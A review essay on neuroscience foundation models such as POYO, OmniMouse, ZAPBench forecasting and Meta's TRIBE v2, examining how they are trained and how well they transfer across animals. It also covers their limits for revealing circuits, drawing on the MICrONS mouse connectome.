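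POYO, the model introduced in *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (2023), avoids both problems by making every spike its own token. Each token holds the spike's time and the neuron's identity, so the recording becomes eight tokens, starting with A at 3 milliseconds, A at 12 and B at 15. The identity is an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns for each neuron. POYO also adds marker tokens for every recorded neuron, because otherwise a silent neuron would look the same as an unrecorded one. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026) does the same.

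A recording can contain thousands of spikes, and the number changes from moment to moment. POYO compresses them into a fixed number of vectors, called latents, so a recording of three neurons ends up in the same format as a recording of three hundred. Each latent collects information from all the spike tokens through a transformer's attention mechanism, which gives some tokens more weight than others. *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* (2026) describes a version in which further layers of attention then combine the latents with one another.

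Calcium imaging gives a continuous trace for each neuron, so models cut the trace into segments. *POCO* (Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) splits 48 samples per neuron into three tokens of 16 samples each. It adds two embeddings to each token, one for the neuron and one for the session. The session embedding can account for differences in brightness or sampling rate. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) adds a third embedding for the animal.

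### Hiding part of the recording

Trainers can hide row B of the table of counts, so that the network has to predict B's five counts from A and C. This task is called co-smoothing. If they hide the last column instead, the task is forecasting. In both cases, the network outputs an expected count for each hidden entry, and training adjusts the network and the embeddings to reduce the Poisson loss.

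OmniMouse trains on 119 masking patterns. The neural target is always the last second of activity in 3,072 neurons, but the unmasked inputs vary. They may be the same neurons' earlier activity, other neurons' activity at the same moment, the video, the animal's running and pupil size, or some combination.

Careless masking can leave information about the hidden values in the model's input. Willeke and colleagues resampled their calcium traces to 30 values a second by interpolation, so a value just before the hidden stretch could depend partly on the first hidden measurement. They therefore left a gap of five values between the visible past and the target.

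A trained model has no embeddings for a new mouse's neurons. According to *NeuroLens* (2026), researchers adapt POYO by freezing the shared network and fitting only embeddings for the new neurons and the session, along with a new output layer. If a new neuron, D, fires in the same circumstances as B did, its embedding will probably end up close to B's.

### From LFADS to OmniMouse

LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems), published in 2018, was an early model of this kind. One recurrent network compresses the spikes from a whole trial into a short list of numbers. A second network starts from that list and generates every neuron's firing rate over the trial. The list is too short to store each spike separately, so the networks have to capture patterns that many neurons share. *NLP4Neuro* (2025) describes the result as a low-dimensional set of features for each trial.

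NDT kept LFADS's self-supervised aim but replaced the recurrent networks with a transformer and trained it by masking. POYO made it easier to pool sessions, but it isn't self-supervised. It learns to output the animal's behaviour, such as hand movement, rather than to reconstruct hidden spikes. POSSM, from *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models* (2025), is also trained on behaviour. It updates an internal state as each short chunk of spikes arrives, which suits devices that must respond in real time.

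Several later models predict both neural activity and behaviour. Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) trained one of these, NDT3, on recordings from monkeys and people in *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*. The human participants typically couldn't make the movements, so the model was trained to predict the movements they were told to attempt or imagine. NEDS, from *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (2025), was trained on data from 27,380 neurons in 83 mice, with neural activity and behaviour hidden in turn. Whether this counts as self-supervised training depends on whether the animal's behaviour is considered a label or part of the recording.

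| Model | Year | Neural input | Training target | Self-supervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFADS | 2018 | Binned spikes | The same spikes | Yes |
| NDT | 2021 | Binned spikes | Hidden spike counts | Yes |
| POYO | 2023 | Single spikes | Behaviour | No |
| NDT3 | 2025 | Binned spikes | Spike counts and behaviour | Partly |
| NEDS | 2025 | Binned spikes | Hidden activity or behaviour | Partly |
| POSSM | 2025 | Single spikes | Behaviour | No |
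| OmniMouse | 2026 | Calcium traces | Hidden activity and behaviour | Partly |

The training target affects what a model is good at. Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026), in *BrainWideBench*, pretrained several models on 126 mice from the brain-wide map and tested them on 13 others. POYO+, a version of POYO that decodes several kinds of behaviour, was best at decoding behaviour, followed by POSSM. POYO+ identified the mouse's choice with 68.9 per cent accuracy, against 63.0 per cent for a POYO trained on a single session. MtM, which hides whole neurons as well as stretches of time, was best at co-smoothing, and NDT-Stitch, a version of NDT with a separate input layer for each session, was best at forecasting. It makes sense that the rankings differ, because a behaviour decoder can discard activity that doesn't help with behaviour.

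Andre and colleagues write that the pretrained models beat the single-session ones on every measure of neural prediction. Their own scores support this only for the better of the two pretrained models on each task. The scores run from 0, for predicting a constant rate, to 1:

| Model | Pretrained on other mice? | Co-smoothing | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFADS | No | 0.176 | 0.144 |
| NDT | No | 0.132 | 0.158 |
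| NDT-Stitch | Yes | 0.157 | 0.177 |
| MtM | Yes | 0.191 | 0.131 |

LFADS, a 2018 design trained on one session at a time, beat NDT-Stitch at co-smoothing and MtM at forecasting. Pretraining helped, but choosing a suitable training task helped about as much.

### What more recordings and larger models buy

OmniMouse is the largest test so far of whether scale helps with single neurons. Its data come from 323 sessions with 73 mice and include more than 2.3 million neurons, all from the visual cortex. Willeke and colleagues varied the amount of data and the size of the model separately. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. These are some of the correlations between predicted and recorded signals:

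| Sessions | Parameters | Forecasting | Prediction from 256 other neurons | Decoding behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 million | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 323 | 5 million | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 323 | 80 million | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 323 | 300 million | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The neural scores are raw correlations on single trials, so they look low and can't be compared with normalised ones.

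Training on forty times as many sessions raised the forecasting score by 0.04, and using sixteen times as many parameters raised it by another 0.03. Increasing the model's size from 80 million to 300 million parameters barely improved its performance on any task. Willeke and colleagues conclude that brain models are limited by data. Language models, in contrast, mostly keep improving as they grow because there is so much text to train them on.

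The levelling off is unlikely to mean that the models had reached the noise ceiling, because extra sessions would then not have helped. Willeke and colleagues trained models of 5, 20 and 80 million parameters on nested sets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions, and all three sizes improved as the sets grew. The larger models overtook the smaller ones only once there were enough sessions. When it also received the video, the 80-million-parameter model was still improving beyond 100 sessions.

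The seven mice used for testing were in every training set, so the data curves show how much recordings of other mice help with mice the model has already seen, not how well it handles new ones. The number of neurons, the number of animals and the variety of videos also increased together, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered.

The gains from data are also small compared with the gains from design. On the same eight sessions, OmniMouse scored 0.18 at forecasting and 0.25 at prediction from other neurons, while MtM scored 0.12 and 0.07. MtM was built for spikes, so it may perform below its best on calcium traces. Willeke and colleagues call the further gains from data modest, since 60,000 neurons from eight mice already give good predictions. They hope that richer data will bring sudden new abilities, as they say happened with language models, but their own curves show only smooth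 improvement.

Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with spikes from the motor cortex. They trained NDT3 on up to about 1,750 hours of recordings, which they round to 2,000, from more than 30 monkeys and people, and tested it on eight other datasets. A model with 45 million parameters improved as its training data grew from 1.5 to 200 hours, but didn't improve further with 2,000. A model with 350 million parameters did better with 2,000 hours than with 200, but the difference wasn't significant.

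Pretraining also stopped helping once about 1.5 hours of data from the target task were available. Beyond that point, a model trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, and both kept improving with more data from that task.

### When recordings don't mix

Ye and colleagues use an imaginary brain with two noisy neurons to explain why data from other animals may be of limited use. One neuron fires when the animal moves left and the other when it moves right. No amount of data from other brains can show which neuron is which. Finding out requires recording these two neurons until the noise averages out, and those recordings already provide much of what a model needs to learn about them.

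One model had 1.5 hours of data from a monkey. Adding 200 hours from ten other monkeys didn't improve its performance on that monkey, while adding 200 hours from the same monkey improved it a little.

Part of the problem is NDT3's input format. The model groups electrode channels into tokens of 32, so each channel has a fixed position. Ye and colleagues shifted the channels of a test session by 16 positions, half a token. Other sessions from the same monkey, which had been very useful, then became no more useful than sessions from a different monkey. A model that gives each neuron its own embedding might handle such shifts better. Ye and colleagues leave open whether the limits they found come from neural data in general or from their own methods.

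Even sessions from similar experiments aren't interchangeable. In *Data Heterogeneity Limits the Scaling Effect of Pretraining Neural Data Transformers*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that models pretrained on as few as five selected sessions outperformed models pretrained on all 84. When the sessions covered different brain regions, adding more of them helped less. According to the workshop version, *Not All Sessions Are Equal*, they chose the five by testing how well models trained on single sessions did after fine-tuning. That takes a lot of work before pretraining, so the method isn't practical yet. But the result does mean that the number of sessions used to train a model is a poor measure of how much useful data it had.

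### Forecasting the brain of a larval zebrafish

Unlike a mouse, a larval zebrafish is small and transparent enough for a microscope to film most of its brain at once. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) filmed 71,721 neurons in one fish for two hours while it watched nine kinds of visual display and tried to swim. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that this is 70 to 80 per cent of the fish's neurons. Each scan of the brain took 0.914 seconds, so the recording shows slow changes in activity, not individual spikes.

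A model in ZAPBench receives either 4 or 256 scans and forecasts the next 32, which span about half a minute. Its score is the mean absolute difference between forecast and recorded activity. Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two baselines that involve no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average activity. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the display.

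Most models beat both baselines overall. But with four scans of context, only 53 of 120 runs beat the lookup baseline at the 32nd forecast step. That baseline is a table of average responses and contains no mechanism. The models did better with 256 scans of context.

Information about other neurons improved forecasts surprisingly little. With 256 scans of context, a network that forecast each neuron from its own past alone was about as accurate as networks that combined neurons. In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) made better use of the other neurons by feeding the video to a network. With four scans of context, this cut the one-step-ahead error by about 8 percentage points compared with the best model that used the neurons' separate traces. With 256 scans, the advantage was at most 2 points and disappeared after the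 first few steps.

To find out where the improvement came from, Immer and colleagues made artificial films in which each cell had a uniform brightness. The network forecast these as accurately as the real film. When the researchers randomly swapped activity between cells, the error rose by only about 2 per cent, from 0.0267 to 0.0272. The network therefore benefited slightly from the arrangement of activity across the brain.

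Forecasts get worse further into the future, and the baselines suggest that recent activity becomes less useful within seconds. With long context, the best averaging baseline used a neuron's last four scans to forecast the first ten steps and its last 128 scans to forecast the rest. After about nine seconds, then, a neuron's average over the past two minutes predicted its activity better than its average over the past few seconds.

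Duan and colleagues found that POCO's error rose gradually over 16 steps, which is about 3 seconds in their mouse recordings and 8 to 15 seconds in their zebrafish recordings. They scored POCO against a forecast that repeats the last recorded value, which is hard to beat over short periods because calcium signals change slowly. A score of 0.25 means that the model's squared error is a quarter lower than that forecast's. For single neurons in two sets of zebrafish recordings, POCO scored 0.429 and 0.251, while a network that forecast each neuron from its own past scored 0.417 and 0.254. Duan and colleagues say that POCO outperformed all the baselines on these recordings, but the simpler network scored about the same on the second set.

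Scores without a baseline are harder to interpret. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02 for the probability that a neuron spikes at the next step, and finds that errors grow less than proportionally with the length of the forecast. However, if most neurons are silent most of the time, a model that always predicted a probability near zero could also have a very small error.

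ZAPBench has no known ceiling either. The displays weren't repeated often enough to estimate the noise, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error a better model could remove. More information about the fish might improve the forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), which used an AI system to write forecasting programs for ZAPBench, suggests adding the wiring diagram that biologists were reconstructing from the same fish.

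Data from other fish did not help. Immer and colleagues pretrained their network on either two or eight other fish before training it on the ZAPBench fish:

| Training data | Error |
|---|---|
| ZAPBench fish only | 0.02573 |
| Pretraining on 2 other fish | 0.02590 |
| Pretraining on 8 other fish | 0.02591 |
| ZAPBench fish, with about 14 per cent more data | 0.02534 |

They suspect that differences between the recordings, such as in signal and noise levels, got in the way.

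### Do animals share patterns of activity?

When pretraining on other animals does help, the usual explanation is that the animals share patterns of joint activity. Suppose all activity in a brain region is a mixture of two patterns, with strengths *x* and *y* that change over time. In one mouse, neuron A fires at a rate of 2*x*, B at *x* + *y*, and C at *y*. If A's rate is 6 and C's is 1, then *x* is 3, *y* is 1, and B's rate is 4. A model can fill in a hidden neuron's activity this way without any information about synapses.

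A second mouse has different neurons, say D, whose activity is 3*x*, and E, whose activity is *x* + 2*y*. If *x* and *y* rise and fall in the same way in both mice, the shared part of the model already captures how they change, and researchers only have to find the weights for D and E.

The Transmitter gives examples of such patterns. When monkeys make a decision about two stimuli shown one after the other, all the neurons in their prefrontal cortex take part in both the pattern for what each stimulus was and the pattern for when it came. Similarly, the same neurons in the motor cortex help prepare a movement and carry it out. Different species may also share patterns. After pretraining on recordings from other primates, POSSM achieved the best results of its time at decoding handwriting that people imagined.

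A model can benefit from pretraining without using the shared patterns, so the essay is too quick to conclude that findings like these explain why foundation models work. Ye and colleagues tested this with a monkey that pushed in eight directions, training decoders on three directions and testing them on the other five. When they reduced the neural activity to two dimensions, the directions were arranged in a circle, and a simple linear decoder got the untrained directions roughly right. But even after 2,000 hours of pretraining, NDT3 hadn't learned to use this pattern and mostly predicted one of the three directions it had been trained on.

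Models can also exploit the way experiments are run. Many recordings consist of short, repeated trials, so the time since a trial began predicts movement well, whatever the neurons are doing. When Ye and colleagues trained some models from scratch on data cut into trials and tested them on a continuous stream, the models did worse than a trivial prediction. Pretrained models lost less accuracy, so pretraining made them less dependent on trial structure. But Ye and colleagues warn that trial structure, rather than anything about the brain, might explain why NDT3 also improved predictions in brain areas that control eye movements, even though it was pretrained mainly on the motor cortex. The same worry applies to BrainWideBench, where all the mice do the same task in the same kind of apparatus.

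A model can predict well on new animals without learning much about where each neuron is in the brain. Andre and colleagues tried to identify which of ten broad brain regions a neuron came from, using the embeddings of four models that predict behaviour or neural activity. The models scored between 0.07 and 0.19, while random guessing scores at most about 0.1. Using the intervals between a neuron's spikes instead scored between 0.26 and 0.52, and NuCLR, a model designed to capture the identity of neurons, reached 0.65. But anatomical information can emerge from prediction, as Duan and colleagues found when POCO's embeddings grouped neurons by brain region without any anatomical labels.

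Shared patterns of activity are probably real and probably account for some of the transfer, but they don't show that the underlying circuits are alike. Two mice that see the same stimulus and turn the same wheel would have some similar activity even if their wiring differed. Models that fit activity well can also recover the wrong dynamics.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by shuffling each neuron's trials among trials of the same type in the pretraining recordings. This would keep the timing of the trials and each neuron's average response, but destroy the moment-to-moment relations between neurons. If a model pretrained on the shuffled data transferred to new animals just as well, the average response to the task would have been enough for transfer, and the transfer would not be evidence that animals share anything more.

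## Models that predict responses to what is seen and heard

Models that predict brain activity from a stimulus have an advantage when researchers pool recordings. A video is the same whichever mouse watches it, so the shared part of the model always receives the same kind of input. This may be why pooling helped the mouse model of Wang and colleagues more clearly than it helped the zebrafish forecasting models, though this is a guess because the animals and tasks also differ.

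### The four parts of the mouse model

A mouse moves its eyes even when its head is fixed, so a given spot on the retina receives light from different parts of the screen at different moments. To correct for this, the perspective module uses a small network to convert pupil position into three angles of eye rotation. It then traces rays from a grid of points on a simulated retina to the screen and takes the brightness of the video where each ray lands. When Wang and colleagues removed this module, accuracy fell by 2.3 per cent.

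The modulation module receives the mouse's running speed, pupil size and how fast the pupil size is changing. It condenses these into eight numbers that represent the mouse's level of arousal and passes them to the core.

Most of the computation happens in the core. It begins with 3D convolutions, small filters that slide across the picture and span several successive frames. A filter can therefore respond to an edge moving left and ignore the same edge moving right. The filters cover only present and past frames, since a neuron can't respond to what hasn't happened yet. A recurrent network then carries information from one frame to the next and takes in the eight arousal numbers. The core outputs 512 feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one feature is present at each place in the scene.

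The readout module turns these maps into a prediction for each recorded neuron. It gives the neuron one position in the scene and 512 readout weights, and computes

response = exp(*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*f*₅₁₂ + *b*)

where the *f*s are the strengths of the features at the neuron's position, the *w*s are its weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose there were only three features, with strengths 2, 0.5 and 1, and a neuron had weights of 0.6, −0.8 and 0.2 and a constant of −0.3. The sum would be 0.7 and the predicted response about 2.0. Another neuron at the same position would use the same features with different weights. These weights also help to predict a neuron's type and wiring, although training used no anatomical data.

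Wang and colleagues first tested this design without pooling. On an earlier group's recordings from three mice, their model was 25 to 46 per cent more accurate than the best previous model. Both models had the same data in this comparison, so the gain must have come from the design, although Wang and colleagues name the larger dataset as the main reason for their model's performance.

### Fitting a new mouse

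Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the core on eight of these mice, pooling about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos. They then froze the core and fitted new perspective, modulation and readout modules for each of four other mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of that mouse's responses to natural videos. As a control, they trained all four modules from scratch on the same data.

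With the core frozen, the model has only 515 numbers to learn for each neuron: two for its position, 512 weights and the constant. Sixteen minutes of imaging provide about 6,000 measurements per neuron for estimating them. A model trained from scratch must use the same 16 minutes to learn how to process video as well.

Models with the frozen core reached a median normalised correlation of 0.65 in all four mice with less than 30 minutes of new data, while models built from scratch needed more than 60 minutes. Both kinds of model had the same architecture, so the difference must come from the other mice's recordings. A score of 0.65 is good for the field, but it means the model captures only about 42 per cent of the explainable variance in a typical neuron.

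The saving is most useful when an experiment can't be extended. MICrONS, a project that mapped the wiring of one mouse's visual cortex, had to finish imaging the living animal before slicing its brain for electron microscopy. Its 14 imaging sessions yielded an average of 42 minutes of training data each. Models trained from scratch on single sessions scored between 0.48 and 0.65, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for models with the frozen core.

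### Five kinds of stimulus that played no part in training

Earlier models trained on natural videos had struggled with artificial patterns. Wang and colleagues therefore tested theirs on five kinds of stimulus that they had kept out of the training of every module:

| Stimulus | What the mouse saw | What natural videos have in common with it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Still photographs | Scenes and objects |
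| Drifting Gabor patches | Blurred patches of moving stripes, a new one each second | Moving edges |
| Flashing dots | Soft-edged spots, each lasting 0.3 seconds | Sudden local changes in brightness |
| Directional pink noise | A random texture drifting in one direction | Movement with a consistent direction |
| Random dot patterns | Fields of dots that shifted, expanded, contracted or rotated | The flow of a scene past a moving camera |

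The models with the frozen core were more accurate than those built from scratch on all five. For the drifting Gabor patches, the frozen-core models passed a median score of 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while the others needed more than an hour.

A network trained from scratch on one mouse's responses to films could also predict that mouse's responses to moving stripes, so predicting responses to new kinds of stimuli doesn't depend on pooling recordings across mice. But pooling greatly reduced the amount of data needed from each new mouse.

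Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model reproduced the well-known preference of visual neurons for edges at a particular angle. They showed the drifting noise to three mice at 16 directions and ran the same stimuli through each mouse's model, which gave them measured and predicted preferred orientations for about 30,000 neurons. The median difference between the two was 4 degrees among the 11 per cent of neurons with the most selective predicted responses, and 7 degrees in a broader group of 43 per cent. This is a close match, since random guesses would be off by a median of 45 degrees and the orientations tested were 22.5 degrees apart. The comparison leaves out the 57 per cent of neurons with weaker tuning, which is reasonable because a neuron that responds almost equally to all angles has no clear preference to predict. The model also closely matched preferred locations, with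 a median difference of about 2 degrees of visual angle among neurons that responded strongly to dots in one place.

Only the images were new in these tests. The mouse always stood on a treadmill with its head fixed, and nothing it did changed what the screen showed. The edges, flicker and movement in the artificial patterns also occur in natural films, though mixed together, so a model that had learned how each neuron responds to local edges and movement could do well on all five. Earlier models failed to generalize from films to stripes, so this is still progress, but it is far easier than predicting responses in a mouse that walks around a room and chooses where to look. Wang and colleagues say that they modelled parts of the visual system under passive viewing, and they propose recording freely moving animals next.

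### TRIBE v2, a model of human brain scans

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes it as "a digital twin of human neural activity". This is a looser use of the term than in mouse neuroscience, because TRIBE v2 doesn't model individual neurons and mostly predicts a group's average response.

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which consists largely of three existing AI networks that were never trained on brain data. One processes the video, another the sound, and the third, the language model Llama 3.2, the words. The researchers left these networks unchanged and trained a transformer on fMRI data to combine their outputs over stretches of 100 seconds. A final layer, with separate weights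 for each person, converts the result into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex. One time in ten during training, the model replaced the personal weights with a common set, which came to represent a typical person. TRIBE v2 uses this set to make predictions for people it has no data from.

In its announcement, Meta described a dataset of more than 700 volunteers, but only 25 of them supplied the original training data, about 452 hours of scans. The other 695 were used for testing, an unusually large number for a test of generalisation.

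For the best of the test datasets, in which 176 people watched films in a powerful scanner, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. This was about twice the correlation between the median participant's own scan and that average. A model can outperform a single scan in this way without predicting the shared response well, because one person's scan is very noisy and a model's prediction has no measurement noise. Suppose that the response people share has a variance of 1, and that noise and individual differences add 24. One person's scan would then have a correlation of only 0.2 with the shared response. A model could reach twice that, 0.4, while capturing just 16 per cent of the shared variance. The 0.4 for TRIBE v2 is also a raw correlation, so it cannot be compared with the mouse model's 0.65.

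The comparison with a simpler model is more informative. D'Ascoli and colleagues built a linear version that received the same outputs from the three frozen networks but had no transformer, and TRIBE v2 beat it on every dataset. They then adapted TRIBE v2 to each new person with at most an hour of that person's scans. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also updated the shared part of the network. The adapted models scored two to four times as high as linear models trained from scratch on the same person. For people who had spent many hours in the scanner, accuracy rose with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off.

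D'Ascoli and colleagues then used the model to repeat classic experiments. To locate the area that responds to faces, experimenters flash pictures of faces and of other things, and subtract the response to the other things from the response to faces. The researchers did the same with TRIBE v2, feeding it a picture for one second in every eight. The subtraction picked out the known areas for faces, places, bodies and written words, and the predicted maps resembled those from real scans. Experiments with speech and written language gave similar results. The model predicted a stronger response to sentences than to lists of unconnected words in areas that handle meaning, mainly in the left hemisphere.

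Flashed pictures are quite unlike films, so TRIBE v2 succeeded on new kinds of input. But films are full of faces and buildings, and the frozen video network could probably tell them apart before it was connected to any brain data. If so, TRIBE v2 only had to learn which parts of the cortex become active when a face is on the screen. D'Ascoli and colleagues also describe the model as a platform for studying neural function "through intervention". In these experiments, they changed the model's input and did not alter a brain.

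In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) gave TRIBE v2 the bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts from an earlier human study and compared its predictions with that study's scans. They point out that agreement of this kind is evidence about the model, not independent evidence for the human findings.

### The maps that TRIBE v2 lacks

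The early visual cortex is laid out as a map of the scene. Neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and the left half of the scene activates the right half of the brain. The primary auditory cortex has a similar map of sound frequencies, from low to high. D'Ascoli and colleagues expected TRIBE v2 to do worse in areas with a map of the scene, because they had averaged the video network's output over the whole picture to save memory. Averaging discards information about where things are in the picture. The mouse model, in contrast, gives every neuron a position.

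*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 for these maps with the stimuli that scanner studies use. A checkerboard flickering on one side of the screen produced almost no difference between the predicted responses of the two halves of the visual cortex. The usual rotating wedges revealed no map of angles around the centre of gaze. Signs of a map of distance from the centre appeared with some designs of the test rings but not others, so Strawa attributes them to overall properties of the image. Strawa had first checked the method on a stand-in model with maps built in, and it recovered them.

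The frequency map was missing too. When Strawa played tones covering five octaves to TRIBE v2, every point in the predicted auditory cortex responded, but nearly all preferred the same frequency. The middle half of the preferred frequencies fell within 0.14 octaves, compared with 2.0 in the stand-in. Averaging over the picture can't explain this result, because the model processes sound in a different network. Strawa suggests that the training data, mostly speech and film sound, may be responsible.

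TRIBE v2 located the area that responds to motion. This area makes up 0.42 per cent of the cortex, but it contained 22 per cent of the points that responded most strongly to moving dots. The share fell to about 11 per cent when Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the videos, a change that shouldn't matter to a brain.

TRIBE v2 therefore predicts responses to films across most of the cortex but lacks the best-known feature of the visual areas. Scores on natural films hadn't revealed this, presumably because a model can predict many of the responses by tracking what is on the screen without tracking where it is. TRIBE v2 could be useful for piloting an experiment about faces or motion, but it would be useless for planning one about the left and right visual fields.

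### Letters and sounds

Models can also predict a brain area's activity well by using the wrong information. In the clearest case, language models trained only on text predict activity in the early auditory cortex of people listening to stories, even though the models have never received any sound.

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, worked out why text models can predict activity in the auditory cortex. They used fMRI scans of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories. For each voxel, they fitted a weighted sum of the numbers inside a language model, such as GPT-2, to the recorded activity. They suspected that the predictions worked partly because words with more letters usually have more sounds. "Cat" has three of each, and "planet" has six. A text model carries information about a word's letters, so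 it could predict the auditory cortex's response to the word's sounds.

To test this, Oota and colleagues removed simple features of the text, such as the number of letters, from the language models' activations. Suppose one activation, a number inside the model, goes up by 2 for every extra letter in a passage and also varies with the passage's meaning. A regression can estimate the 2, and subtracting twice the letter count then leaves the part that varies with meaning. They did this for all the activations and used what remained to fit the brain data again.

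The text models lost almost all of their ability to predict the early auditory cortex but kept most of their ability to predict regions that process the meaning of language. Models trained on speech still predicted the early auditory cortex after the researchers removed simple features of the sound, but they could no longer predict the language regions. Their earlier success there had come from features such as which speech sounds a passage contained.

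The method removes only linear traces of a feature. That is enough here, because brain activity is also predicted from a weighted sum, which can't pick up nonlinear traces. The study had only six participants, but the pattern held across several models.

Held-out data couldn't have revealed the problem, because letters and sounds go together in the held-out stories just as they do in the training stories. Lists of unusual words could have revealed it. "Thought" has seven letters and three sounds, while "box" has three letters and four sounds. A model that relied on letters would predict a larger response to a list of words like "thought" than to a list of words like "box", but the auditory cortex should respond more to the second list if the number of sounds drives its response. However, a researcher would only think of trying such lists after suspecting that the model relied on letters.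 Toneva, who took part in the study, writes that the team caught the error only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. A similar coincidence could go unnoticed for years in a region they understand less well.

One response is brain-tuning, Toneva's method of adjusting language models to brain recordings. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports that this improved two speech models' fit to the language regions, where speech models had failed, and left their fit to the primary auditory regions about the same. The better fit could still come from a new coincidental correlation, but Toneva says the tuned models use features beyond word length.

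### What fMRI leaves open about circuits

We would learn little about circuits even from a model that used the right information to predict a brain scan. For example, a voxel might contain 200,000 neurons. In one brain, half of them fire 10 spikes a second for faces and none for houses, and the other half do the reverse. In a second brain, every neuron fires 5 spikes a second for both. Both voxels produce a million spikes a second in total, whichever picture is showing. If the blood signal followed total spiking exactly, both voxels would give the same signal and one model would predict them perfectly, even though only the first contains neurons that distinguish faces from houses.

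TRIBE v2 also can't show which neurons fired first, because it predicts one value per second and a signal can cross many synapses in that time. A good fit to a scan doesn't establish what caused the activity. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* points out that this is true even of models with explicit terms for receptors and synapses, because several different molecular changes can produce the same large-scale signal. TRIBE v2 has no such terms, so researchers couldn't use it to ask what would happen if, say, a drug strengthened inhibition.

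Stanford University plans to get more detail by combining two kinds of scanner. Through its Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, it intends to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That would be an average of 140 hours per person, and about 31 times as much data as TRIBE v2 was trained on. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford hasn't disclosed how much.

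Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten recording campaigns, each adding a new area of mental function. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They do this in an fMRI scanner that resolves details of about a millimetre and, separately, during magnetoencephalography, in which they wear sensors that track the brain's magnetic fields by the millisecond. These tasks go beyond TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli and colleagues concede treats the brain as a passive observer.

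The institute's "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either method, and that this detail will rival recordings from inside the brain. Combining the two methods should rule out some possibilities that each leaves open. For example, a pattern of activity that fits the fMRI data might have the wrong timing for the magnetic data. But there are far more neurons than measurements, and the two imaginary brains with their face and house neurons could still produce matching data in both scanners. Any detail that the recordings don't determine would have to come from the model's assumptions about how neurons behave.

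The institute plans to validate its models on held-out conditions and other groups' datasets, and to compare them with simpler baselines. Those checks can show how well a model predicts scans. Testing the super-resolution hypothesis requires a comparison with recordings from electrodes inside the brain, such as those that surgeons implant in some people with epilepsy, and the published plan doesn't specify one.

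## Anatomy, wiring and tuning found with the mouse model

The best evidence that neuroscientists have learned something about circuits from brain foundation models comes mostly from one mouse. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to activity in its visual cortex, and other researchers mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. The model's training data included no anatomy, so researchers could test whether its learned parameters predicted a neuron's shape and connections.

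Each result combines the model's estimate of what makes a neuron respond with a measurement made independently of the model, such as a count of synapses. A conclusion based on the model alone is still only a prediction.

### One mouse, filmed and then sliced

The data come from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes how the team used calcium imaging to record about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched natural and artificial videos. The neurons lay in a block of roughly a cubic millimetre spanning the primary visual cortex and three higher visual areas. The team then imaged the block with an electron microscope, and software reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

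People then matched by hand 13,952 excitatory neurons in the electron microscope images to the same cells in the calcium imaging recordings, using nearby cell bodies and blood vessels as landmarks.

Tracing errors were a bigger problem. The software sometimes merges pieces of two cells or splits one fibre in two. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, were nearly complete. Axons, the thin output fibres, needed extensive manual correction, so researchers have reliably mapped the outputs of only a small number of neurons. Automatic synapse detection worked better. About 96 per cent of the synapses it marked were real, and it found 89 per cent of those present.

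### Reading area and cell type from the weights

The model describes each neuron by a position in the visual scene and 512 readout weights, which Wang and colleagues call its "functional barcode". The positions alone reproduced the map of the visual scene across the cortex that earlier mapping experiments had found, including its reversal of direction at the border between the primary visual cortex and its neighbours.

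Wang and colleagues then used each neuron's weights to predict which of the four visual areas it belonged to. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each weight by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. They trained it on nine-tenths of the neurons and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every neuron had been tested. Balanced accuracy, the share of neurons classified correctly in each area, averaged over the four areas, was 68 per cent. Guessing at random or always naming the largest area would score 25 per cent.

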